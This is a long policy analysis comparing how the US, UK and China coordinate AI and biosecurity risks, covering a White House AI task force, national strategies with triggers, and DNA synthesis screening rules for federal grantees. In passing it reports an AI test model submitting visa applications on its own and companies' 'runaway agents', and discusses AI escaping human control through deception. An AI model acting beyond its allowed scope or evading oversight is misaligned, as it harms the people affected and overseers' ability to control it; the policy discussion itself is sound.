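| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Runs a working group on the company accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Department of Defense, where he is the under secretary in charge of technology | Builds the system through which AI developers report incidents |
| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Works with Cairncross on protecting government systems from AI-powered attacks |
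| Andrew Ferguson | Federal Trade Commission, where he is chairman | Brings the commission's power to sue companies that deceive consumers |

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the tasks of Clayton and Michael, and Emergent's account of the November meeting describes Kupor's. None of the four leaders runs a health, agriculture or emergency agency.

The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the week of the first meeting, the leaders warned all AI companies against late notification and inadequate repairs, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not attach a penalty, and attendees discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Stan.

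Michael's reporting system may prove to be the most useful part of this work. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. By the meeting on 12 November he could describe progress on national standards for what developers report. A single federal protocol would suit companies better than separate reports to California and New York, and would get the information to people who can compare it with intelligence. But the federal protocol relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily, while the states can enforce their deadlines.

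The protocol should also be open to people who do not build models, such as the university laboratory in the earlier example. A university biologist may not think to send such a finding to the Department of Defense, or may not want to. The protocol could name a health agency as a second place to send reports and require that agency to pass them on.

### The report from the president's science advisers

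At its first meeting, the force also agreed to commission PCAST, whose outside members come almost entirely from technology companies, to report on three areas of AI risk.

The first area is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. The council will find plenty of evidence here, because attackers already use AI against banks, hospitals and government websites. This area also includes the slower risk of an electricity grid that nobody can run by hand. A council that looks only at attacks would miss this risk, because it can arise without an attacker.

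The council would have much less evidence on biosecurity and dual-use applications. It could examine whether models help novices or experts to make pathogens, which laboratory tools deserve restrictions, and whether DNA firms should check orders more strictly. It would have to rely mostly on existing tests, because Hong's laboratory trial of novices took more than six months from start to publication, and nobody could design, run and publish a larger one between October and February.

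"Model control and accountability" covers whether people can keep an AI system within its instructions, and who is accountable when they fail. It would include the most severe long-term risk, which is AI systems too capable for anyone to oversee. PCAST will have to say whether it shares the doubts about current safety techniques that the UK AI Security Institute raised with the UK prime minister in November. Several of the council's members lead companies that are building advanced AI systems.

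These headings don't specify how far ahead the council should look. Because the evidence on cyber attacks is best, the easiest report to write would cover next year's attacks in detail and the other two areas briefly. The task force could prevent this by asking for a ten-year judgement in each area, with a statement of confidence.

The council's independence from the task force is also limited. One of its chairs, Sacks, is a member of the task force, and the other, Kratsios, attended the task force's November meeting, according to Emergent. Both helped to shape the voluntary approach, and a council report that criticised it would need their agreement.

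PCAST had not published the report by early December. Publication matters especially to the public because the open-meeting rules that bind PCAST probably do not cover the task force.

### What the task force has produced so far

The force's clearest product is a statement of 13 November. *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026) explains that the statement encourages regulators to be lenient, for at least 12 months, with companies that suffer AI-powered cyber attacks. The force argued that AI had changed the risks so much that earlier standards for punishing a company after an attack "may be outdated". It also feared that strict enforcement would have a "chilling effect" on reporting.

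Uren thinks this makes sense in the short term, because it would be perverse to punish a company for security settings that were adequate a year ago. He would have liked the force to look further ahead, for example by giving organisations more freedom to experiment with AI in their own defence. A company that has 12 months of leniency and no duty to improve may do nothing in that time.

Emergent instead describes this recommendation as relief for AI developers that report incidents. Leniency is easy to defend for a hospital that suffered an attack, but giving it to the company whose model carried out the attack could remove one of that company's main reasons to be careful, unless the leniency applied only to prompt and complete reports. Regulators will need to know whether the force means victims or developers.

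The recommendation also applies only to federal regulators, so a bank that reports an attack could still face lawsuits from its customers or a state attorney general. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about threats, but it was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it.

On 7 December the administration told regulatory agencies to review their policies on cyber incidents immediately and to take any lawful measures needed to encourage voluntary reporting, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). The instruction came less than four weeks after the task force's advice, which is very fast for US regulation. It is also the best evidence so far that the task force can get something done.

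Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted much more, as they told Clayton in a letter of 17 November (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wrote that a "coordinated national strategy" was missing, and asked for a plan that would assign responsibilities to each agency, set measurable milestones, and state what money and legal powers the work needs. They also proposed a national challenge to shorten the time between finding a serious software flaw and protecting people from it. The month before, a critical flaw in PHP, which runs millions of websites, had forced governments and companies to take sites offline.

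The senators' request closely matches what a coordinating body should deliver. But their letter concerns cyber attacks and leaves out biology, and the force's public work by early December was limited in almost the same way.

### Does this design suit long-term risks?

Having the head of US intelligence as chair has some clear advantages. Clayton can read secret reports about what foreign governments and criminals are doing with AI, and combine them with what companies disclose. His office also has long experience of coordination, because Congress created it in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to make the intelligence agencies share what they knew. Unlike the Commerce Department, it has no duty to help American companies sell their products.

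The drawbacks are at least as large. Intelligence agencies look mainly for foreign enemies, but an American company could lose control of its own system with no enemy involved. Companies that run hospitals or water systems may also hesitate to describe their weaknesses to agencies that work in secret. Clayton's office has also lost some of its capacity to look ahead. In August 2025, under his predecessor Tulsi Gabbard, it announced the closure of the group that wrote its long-range *Global Trends* reports, and moved the work of its counterproliferation and biosecurity centre to other units.

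CISA already has working relationships with the companies that run essential services, but it has been absent from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could therefore have trouble working with those companies. The June order had at least named CISA as a partner. Adding CISA's director to the working group that protects government systems would require no extra funding.

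A 120-day deadline is reasonable for an incident-reporting system, since models are breaking into computers now. It is long enough to assign responsibilities and collect what agencies already know, but too short for new experiments and much too short to see whether any of the force's measures work. A report in February could still help with long-term risks if it named an office to continue the work and gave it staff. Otherwise, nobody will be responsible for following up the recommendations.

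The administration has explained why it relies on voluntary commitments. In the opening of the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credits America's lead in AI partly to his refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Voluntary measures are also quick because they don't require Congress to act, and a company that fears punishment will consult its lawyers before contacting the government.

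However, the events that led to the task force are evidence against relying on goodwill. Many companies did not report their runaway agents promptly, although they could have. Voluntary rules also do not cover developers that never signed up to them, and these may be the least careful.

One possible compromise is an industry body that sets and enforces its own standards. Clayton may let the companies create one, according to Daws. He would know this arrangement from finance, since he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers have to join an industry body called FINRA, which can fine or expel them. But FINRA's authority comes from federal law, and the commission can overrule it. An AI body without legal authority could only ask companies to follow its standards, and a company it expelled could keep releasing models.

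Treating biosecurity as one part of AI is harder to judge. It brings biosecurity to the attention of cabinet members who might otherwise ignore it, and it encourages virologists and AI testers to work on the same question. It also reflects the fact that a modern AI model can advise on software and viruses in the same conversation.

But most biological risk does not depend on AI. The task force's work does not cover natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents or pathogens that skilled people design without AI, and some of the best defences, such as checks on DNA orders, have little to do with AI models. An AI task force will tend to look first at what models are allowed to answer, while a biosecurity office would probably start with who can obtain the materials. The United States needs someone to examine access to materials, and the health and agriculture departments that would normally do this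 do not lead any part of the task force.

In *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) argue that the force should prepare for failure. They think the argument over safety and innovation is unlikely to end, so they urge the government to build a defence that does not depend on settling it. This is closer to long-term planning than anything the force has published, but it would need money and years of work, which a body with a four-month deadline cannot promise.

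### The United Kingdom relies on lead departments

In the UK, legal powers and budgets mostly belong to individual ministers, so the Cabinet Office can press departments but rarely command them. A minister with a proposal that affects colleagues usually writes to the members of a cabinet committee and gives them a set time to object. Officials call this a write-round. It is quick when nobody objects strongly, but serious disputes go to a meeting of ministers or to the prime minister.

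In the UK, the lead department for a risk remains responsible for it after news coverage fades. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI and houses the AI Security Institute. The health department leads on pandemics, the environment department on animal and plant diseases, and the Home Office on terrorism. The Cabinet Office coordinates work on biological risks through the 2023 *UK Biological Security Strategy*, which covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. The strategy also promised a minister who would answer to Parliament for all of biological security.

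At working level, the AI Security Institute combines work on AI and biosecurity by testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they announced that it would work with the defence ministry's scientific laboratory. The institute's parent department issued the UK's voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2024. If a British university reported that a model was helping students redesign a virus, the same department could therefore examine the model and revise its guidance to DNA firms. Compulsory screening would need the agreement of other departments and possibly a new law.

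The UK makes individual departments responsible for risks, which is a weakness when a catastrophe affects the work of several. The Covid-19 Inquiry called the country's arrangements for emergency planning "labyrinthine". It recommended that the government stop using lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. In January 2025 the government accepted a stronger role for the Cabinet Office but kept departments responsible for their own risks. Its reasoning has some merit, because epidemiologists work in the health department and would be hard to replace at the centre. But the Cabinet Office must then notice when a department is neglecting a risk and persuade that department to spend its own money on it.

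The British system is probably better for a risk that develops slowly, because its officials stay in post after a task force would have disbanded and a parliamentary committee knows which minister to summon. The American task force has moved faster on incident reporting and includes more senior people. A British prime minister can achieve some of that speed by taking a personal interest, as Andy Burnham has done with the AI Security Institute, but his successor may not share that interest.

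### China coordinates through the party

In China, the Communist Party sets policy and the State Council, the country's cabinet, carries it out. Party commissions rank above the ministries, so they can settle disputes between ministries that a Western coordinating office could only mediate. Several commissions deal with AI. Xi Jinping chairs the cyberspace commission. Its permanent staff also serve as the government's internet regulator and write many of the rules for AI services. A science and technology commission has coordinated research policy since 2023.

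The State Council then assigns the work. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, gave overall coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency. This is a drawback for safety because, like a commerce department, an agency responsible for getting AI into every industry will find it hard to argue for delay.

Biosecurity has a clearer legal structure. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, puts the party's top national security body in charge of decisions. It establishes a coordination mechanism that brings together the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs departments and the military. The mechanism has its own expert committee, and the provinces must set up their own mechanisms. Few countries have written so much of their biosecurity coordination into law.

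AI also has expert committees. The science ministry set one up on AI governance in 2019, which published principles for responsible AI that year. In 2024, a national standards committee issued an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that people could misuse AI to make biological weapons and that humans might lose control of advanced systems. This technical guidance therefore covers both AI and biosecurity, and the same few leaders at the top of the party oversee both, but different ministries handle them at the levels in between.

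Because the Chinese Communist Party controls officials' careers, it can check that policies are carried out more forcefully than the White House or the Cabinet Office can. It sets targets, sends inspectors and punishes people who fail. This works well for carrying out orders but badly for collecting warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new SARS-like illness. Investigators from Beijing later found that the reprimand had been improper. A Chinese AI laboratory would have to report an alarming test result through officials who could lose their jobs over bad news.

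## Writing a national strategy that covers long-term effects

When departments have agreed on a policy, governments often record it in a national strategy, a published document that sets out aims and divides the work. A strategy can remain in place after the officials who wrote it have left, which makes it useful for risks ten or twenty years away, but it can also remain in place when nobody intends to carry it out any more.

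### How officials write a strategy

A national strategy usually goes through a commission, a call for evidence, drafting, clearance, publication, an implementation plan and progress reports. Long-term matters can drop out at any of these stages, as the history of the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) shows.

Ministers set a strategy's scope when they commission it. After Covid-19, UK ministers wanted to replace a strategy from 2018, and they aimed for the country to be "resilient to a spectrum of biological threats" by 2030. That was seven years away, a long time for a minister, but the end date is fixed, so the strategy covers less of the future each year. An official who consults it today is planning for about four years. Ministers could instead require officials to look ten years ahead every time they revise the document.

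In early 2022 the Cabinet Office asked outsiders for evidence. In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, Hobson, Sundaram and nine colleagues (2022) proposed a national coordinating body with standing groups on emerging technology, repeated assessment of new biological tools, and an outside review of progress under the 2018 strategy. A parliamentary committee had already asked for a national biosecurity centre, and the government had refused. The researchers got part of what they wanted when ministers set up a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office and an advisory panel that includes people from industry and universities, but the government still writes its own progress reports.

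A small central team typically drafts the strategy by asking each department for text. Departments tend to offer work they already do and can pay for. The draft may therefore leave out a risk that no department handles yet, unless someone on the central team writes about it.

The draft then goes to clearance, where departments, lawyers and the finance ministry must all accept the wording. Finance officials dislike promises that run past the current budget, and other departments dislike new duties, so the easiest compromise is often a weaker verb. Of the 2023 strategy's 15 long-term commitments, four begin with "continue" and one with "sustain". Four of its 16 short-term commitments required officials only to scope or audit something, or to draw up a plan or roadmap. Such commitments are easier to meet, and the government later announced in its *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026)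 that it had delivered 100% of the short-term ones.

Some of those plans produced results. Officials first promised to scope a "Biothreats Radar", a tool that combines government data and public reports on outbreaks. Fourteen departments and agencies now use it, and officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report.

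Ministers published the strategy in June 2023 and promised annual reports to Parliament. The accompanying summary of the implementation plan sorted the commitments into short, medium and long term but gave no dates for them. In October 2024 a new Labour government adopted its Conservative predecessor's strategy in a statement reproduced by the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2024). The first full progress report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), came out two years after the strategy, and the second a year later. A different minister signed each of the three documents, so the commitments have survived changes of minister.

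The reports set aims for the next 12 months, which helps accountability but hinders long-term work. In 2023 the government also promised an annual forecast of how long-term global trends would affect biological security, with a public version where possible. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted the forecasters to include experts on connected risks such as climate change. The 2026 report lists no such forecast among its achievements or its plans. A forecast is easy to drop when no minister will face questions about a document that was never published. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025 covers some of the same topics, but ministers do not plan to publish it every year.

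### Five tests for any strategy

Suppose a strategy contains this promise about the electricity grid: "We will work with industry to maintain human control of the network." In 2035 nobody could tell whether the government had kept it. A stronger version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

"From January 2029 the energy department will require every grid operator to run part of its network by hand once a year. The department will spend £20 million on training and publish the share of control-room teams that succeed. If the share falls below 90%, operators must stop giving AI systems new tasks until it recovers."

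The second version passes five tests. It has an owner, the energy department, so a parliamentary committee knows whom to question. It has a deadline and money, without which the work would lose out to more urgent business. It has a measure that lets outsiders see whether the policy is working. It also has a trigger, because it states what the response will be and what sign will set it off.

Triggers matter most for long-term risks. A government can't sensibly pay today for every measure it might need in 2036, but it can decide today what evidence would justify each one. Otherwise, officials must argue at the same time about whether the evidence is serious and how to respond, probably in a hurry.

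The five tests show whether anyone can hold a government to its promise, not whether the promise is wise. A department could pass all five by running an exercise that prepares for the wrong kind of failure. Some valuable work, such as basic research on how AI models reason, has no good yearly measure, and a bad measure could do harm by rewarding scientists for easy results. In such cases the strategy should at least name who is responsible for the work and set a date for deciding whether to continue it.

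### Raj Panjabi's triggers for AI and biology

The most developed proposal for triggers in this field comes from Panjabi, a doctor who led biosecurity work in the Biden White House. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

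Panjabi advised him to wait. Officials had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of a real emergency. They compared data from emergency rooms near the village with figures from earlier years and found no unexpected rise. Panjabi argues that this trigger kept officials from either dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one.

He thinks AI in biology needs the same discipline, and he proposes three signs with an action for each:

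| Sign | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent testers try to misuse models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA firm, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers add watermarks and tracing to biological design tools |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA firms, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop DNA machines screen more widely |

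Panjabi is concerned with the step from a design on a screen to a pathogen in a laboratory, which still requires DNA, equipment and skill, so none of these signs is a model answering a dangerous question. He notes that Bill Gates had warned of AI crossing a threshold for biological attack that year, and that no action followed because nobody had decided what action to take.

The first two actions are ways to notice the sign, so a government would have to set them up before it appeared. Without independent tests, officials would probably never learn that a novice had succeeded, and without tracing they might not recognise an AI-generated sequence. The government would still need to decide how to respond, such as who may restrict a model, which firms must stop an order, and how soon the president must hear about it.

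His case for triggers also rests on one success, the correct decision to wait in 2023, and one case is not enough to show how often a trigger would fail.

### Can officials define a trigger in advance?

One objection is that influenza is an easy case, because scientists have followed it for decades and broadly agree on what the start of a pandemic would look like. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic, and the evidence about AI is accumulating gradually, from tests that specialists dispute.

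Panjabi's third sign is difficult to apply because it is unclear how large a "substantial" reduction in the experience someone needs would be. A government could define it as a doubling of novices' success rate in a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. But a new trial would need roughly 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that level, and the original had 153. The trigger would be of little use unless someone funded the measurement.

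Precise triggers can also go out of date. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies and officials could check that number, but it measured the size of the training run rather than the danger, and developers have since learned to get more from the same computing power. A warning sign may also come too late. If someone orders a dangerous sequence designed by a model that anyone can download, the government cannot recall the model.

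These are good reasons to avoid relying on a single dramatic threshold, but they don't justify having no thresholds. A government could attach a small, reversible response to weak evidence and a stronger one to strong evidence. For example, the AI security institute might have to repeat a test within 30 days of a credible report that a model helped a novice. If the institute confirmed the finding, a named minister would have a week to decide on restrictions and record the reasons. Officials could review the warning signs every six months, since the models change about that often.

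A trigger can also depend on what testers cannot rule out. Anthropic used such a trigger in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to a model without having established that the model was dangerous. So workable triggers for AI exist, although a company can change its own. A trigger in a published strategy would be harder to change quietly.

### Four strategies compared

The UK strategy has three American counterparts. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, contains more than 90 recommended actions, most of them intended to speed up American AI. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, released in August 2026, sets research priorities for defence and homeland security.

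| | UK biological security, 2023 | US biodefense, 2022 | US AI Action Plan, 2025 | US science and technology, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | A department for each outcome | Named in 2022, but a key White House unit has since closed | Usually a named agency | Often just "relevant agencies" |
| Deadline | 2030 overall, with yearly aims | Targets in hours and days for a new outbreak | Almost none | None for its work against biological weapons |
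| Money | Mainly departments' own budgets | $88 billion requested | None attached | Separate memo on budget priorities |
| Measure | For some actions | For tests and vaccines | Rarely | None for its work against biological weapons |
| Trigger | Vague | A new outbreak starts the clock | None for AI risks | None for biological threats |
| An action that does well | "Finalise the expansion of the metagenomics programme to 30 active NHS sites" | A test within 12 hours of a pathogen's discovery, and enough vaccine for the country within 130 days | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for national security risks | OSTP updates its list of critical technologies, in the document itself |
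| An action that does badly | Scope options for a law on AI-enabled biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows" | "We will promote innovative technologies and systems" | Give research on controlling AI priority in a later research plan | "A dedicated focus" on homeland defence, including biological threats |

The UK strategy does best. Mauroni's *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy* also praises its clear language and achievable objectives. The example in the table is a metagenomics project, which reads all the genetic material in a sample so that a hospital can find a pathogen nobody was looking for. In 2025 the government aimed to expand the project from 10 hospital trusts to "up to 30". A year later the project had 18 sites, and the government now aims for 30. Because the government gave a number, anyone can measure its progress, but "up to 30" set no minimum, so 18 sites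 also met the original target.

The action on AI-enabled biology addresses a risk more relevant to long-term planning, but it is much weaker. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads that part of the strategy, so responsibility for the action is clear. But ministers promised only to "scope options", and parliamentary time may never allow a law. The strategy's one general trigger is also weak. An "escalation" in threats will lead to a review, but officials did not define an escalation or say what the review could decide.

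The UK's funding is harder to judge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, welcomed the £1.5 billion a year allocated to the work when the strategy came out. Departments must still pay for their own risks "within allocated budgets", according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*. By July 2026 ministers had announced £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres at three sites and £115 million for defences against AI threats, including biological ones. *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides*, an article from King's College London, argues that the main test was always whether investment would match ambition. Laboratories are a sound long-term investment, but they don't help to decide what information about viruses an AI model may give its users.

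The US biodefense strategy shows how a national strategy can lose its owner. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) examined how agencies were carrying out the 2018 version and found that decision-making processes, roles and responsibilities were unclear, according to HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds*. The 2022 version changed who was in charge. The Trump administration later closed the National Security Council's health security unit, according to The Jerusalem Post.

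President Biden's administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, or about $17.6 billion a year, to fund its 2022 national biodefense strategy, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022). Congress did not provide it. The strategy states that "the financing cycle of panic and neglect must end", but an essay republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) claims that no US biodefense plan since 1996 has been fully funded or fully carried out. The 2022 strategy remains the latest version. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urged the administration to revise it, put the national security adviser in charge and hire more biodefense staff.

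The US strategy would therefore have scored well on ownership under the five tests in October 2022, but it would score lower today. Evaluators should repeat the tests every year and contact the owners to check that they are still in place.

The AI Action Plan usually names a responsible agency, which many plans don't do, but it gives almost no dates or funding. In August 2026 a White House official cited it to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as evidence that the administration had been working on AI and biological safety for over a year. The plan shows that officials had thought about the subject, but to show progress, the official would have needed to cite something an agency had finished.

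The August 2026 strategy scores worst, partly because it is a different sort of document. Congress requires OSTP to write one after each new National Security Strategy, and officials use it to set priorities, while budgets and orders supply the details. Even so, agencies may struggle to follow it. Graham (2026) points out in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the strategy calls for attracting global talent, which the National Security Strategy, less than a year earlier, had blamed for undercutting American workers. Agencies could use the two documents to justify opposite decisions about hiring foreign virologists.

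Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, criticises the US strategy for not separately naming open-weight AI (models that anyone can download and run) in its list of 15 critical technologies. She adds that an AI plan was still due from OSTP. The strategy acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for security, and when. Triggers would have fitted naturally there, since their purpose is to deal with uncertainty about timing.

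### How US documents have described very advanced AI

American officials have changed how they talk about very advanced AI more than they have changed their plans for it. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council gave superintelligent machines little weight in current policy, but recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that companies keep the government informed of their progress.

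The council wanted to know when AI reached certain abilities, but did not specify what the government should do when that happened. If near-term policy should be the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified, as the council argued, reaching these milestones would not affect any decision. The council should have said when that view would stop applying, because sufficiently capable AI would call for different policies.

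The main AI order of Trump's first term, signed in February 2019, concentrated on American leadership, research and public trust. Biden's order of October 2023, which lasted 15 months, went much further. It included among the most powerful models those that could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control through deception, and it required developers to report test results. It was the closest that US policy had come to a trigger for advanced AI.

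The 2025 Action Plan acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how their most advanced models work. It presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and recommended research to make the models easier to understand and control. Presented this way, loss of control is a reliability problem that engineers can work on, but it sounds less urgent than a danger to the public.

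Since the order of September 2026, "super intelligence" has been the government's name for AI in general. In 2016 the term referred to a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, but it can now cover a program that sorts tax forms. This makes official documents harder to interpret, because a plan that uses the term throughout may contain nothing about systems that people cannot control. Officials who want to discuss such systems need another term, preferably one defined by what the systems can do.

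### The language of China's plans

China's plans set much more precise targets for the use of AI than for its safety. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The state planning agency is responsible for the plan. On safety, the plan calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, but sets no comparable numerical targets. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan likewise combine wide use of AI with a general promise of better laws and ethical rules.

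Chinese technical guidance is more direct about severe risks. In September 2025 the standards committee revised its *AI Safety Governance Framework* and added a principle on preventing loss of control. But the framework is not law, and it sets no targets that the party could use to judge officials. A provincial leader whose promotion depends on meeting targets has a strong reason to put AI into factories and hospitals by 2027, but less reason to ask whether staff there could still manage without it.

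## Tying research funding to security rules

Because scientists depend on grants, a government that funds research can change how laboratories work without passing a law. It can make following security rules a condition of a grant, which a university must accept to receive the money.

A government that wants laboratories to buy made-to-order DNA only from firms that screen their orders can make this a condition of research grants. A law might take years to pass. With a grant condition, the centre of government publishes a policy, each funding agency adds a clause to its standard terms, and an office at the university checks what its researchers buy. Most universities already have such an office because funders have long set rules on accounting, animal experiments and the treatment of patients. The NIH has enforced its guidelines on genetic engineering through grant conditions since 1976.

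Security conditions on research funding apply only to the people the government funds. The US federal government funds more than half of the research at American universities, but less than a fifth of all research and development in the country. A biotechnology start-up with private investors can ignore the conditions, and so can someone working alone. A later government can also remove them as easily as they were added.

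The rules are also hard to enforce, because the main penalty is to withdraw funding. An agency that exists to support research will hesitate to stop funding a university's cancer laboratories because one virologist bought DNA from a firm the rules don't allow.

### How a White House policy becomes a grant condition

OSTP writes many of these policies but does not award research grants. Those come from agencies such as the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and from the departments of defence, energy and agriculture, so OSTP needs all of them to adopt the same rule.

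Federal agencies negotiate these rules in the National Science and Technology Council, which President Clinton created in 1993. Officially, the president chairs the council and cabinet members attend, but agency officials do nearly all the work in committees and subcommittees, such as the AI subcommittee of 2016. The council can also set up a fast-track group to write a single document on an urgent subject. One such group produced the 2024 rules on DNA orders, according to *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a notice from the DNA supplier Eurofins Genomics to its customers.

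When a temporary group from the agencies that will apply the rule also writes it, its members know which clauses a university can follow. But the group has no reason to stay together once it has published the rule, and each agency then has to enforce it with its own staff. The designers of such a system should decide at the start which office will answer universities' questions and count violations across all the agencies.

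### Three years of rules on DNA orders

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, and private groups began to look for ways to prevent misuse of the technique. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, and the health department issued its first guidance for suppliers in 2010. These measures were voluntary, and the move to compulsory checks began with an order about AI.

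| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 October 2023 | The health department publishes new voluntary guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA and RNA |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's AI order gives OSTP 180 days to write a screening framework |
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP publishes the framework |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the AI order, but the framework remains |
| 26 April 2025 | Researchers with federal grants are due to start complying |
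| 5 May 2025 | Trump orders OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days |
| 3 August 2025 | The 90 days run out with no new framework |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues a national policy, about 15 months late |
| October 2027 | The policy is due to be fully in force |

Biden's order treated DNA screening as a defence against misuse of AI, because anyone who used an AI model to design a pathogen would still need the DNA. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave funding agencies 180 days to require grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the rules. The start date later moved to April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Suppliers qualified by stating that they complied, and the government did not check their statements.

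When Trump revoked the AI order, this framework lost the presidential instruction behind it. The start date for grantees still arrived, and nine days later Trump signed a new order on the safety of biological research, in which he told OSTP to rewrite the rules. He was not trying to weaken screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from a conservative think tank, points out that the new order asked OSTP to add ways of enforcing screening.

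For the next 18 months, laboratories had a framework that the government had promised to change. The health department's web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only to expect an update when the new version was available. A supplier deciding in late 2025 whether to buy better screening software could not know what standard the software would have to meet. By then the White House had cut its biosecurity team, which may explain some of the delay.

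OSTP received plenty of advice during the delay. In July 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged it to involve Congress early and extend the checks to people without federal funding, in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter that asked for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rules they requested would apply to the DNA companies' products, not the AI companies'.

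The same month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) released a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter standards and what legal powers it needed from Congress. Trump's order had already given officials 180 days, until November 2025, to draft legislative proposals.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening covers anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including partners who receive it through another recipient's grant. All of these recipients may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers".

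A researcher with an NIH grant who orders a gene fragment must choose a firm from a public list that the health and agriculture departments keep together, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. The firm verifies the researcher's identity. If the sequence has 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), the firm also submits it to a screener, a service that compares it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, must have tested and verified that screener.

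If the screener flags a researcher's DNA order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The firm reports any concerns it cannot resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years. These details come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. If the researcher prints the DNA in her own laboratory instead, the machine must refuse the job until a verified screener authorises it, with limited exceptions for working offline.

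A researcher who violates the policy can lose her funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The government can also hold her whole institution responsible. The policy makes compliance part of the government's decision to pay, so a university that falsely says it complies could face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. This threat may matter more than the five-year ban, because the government can recover money without shutting down a university's research.

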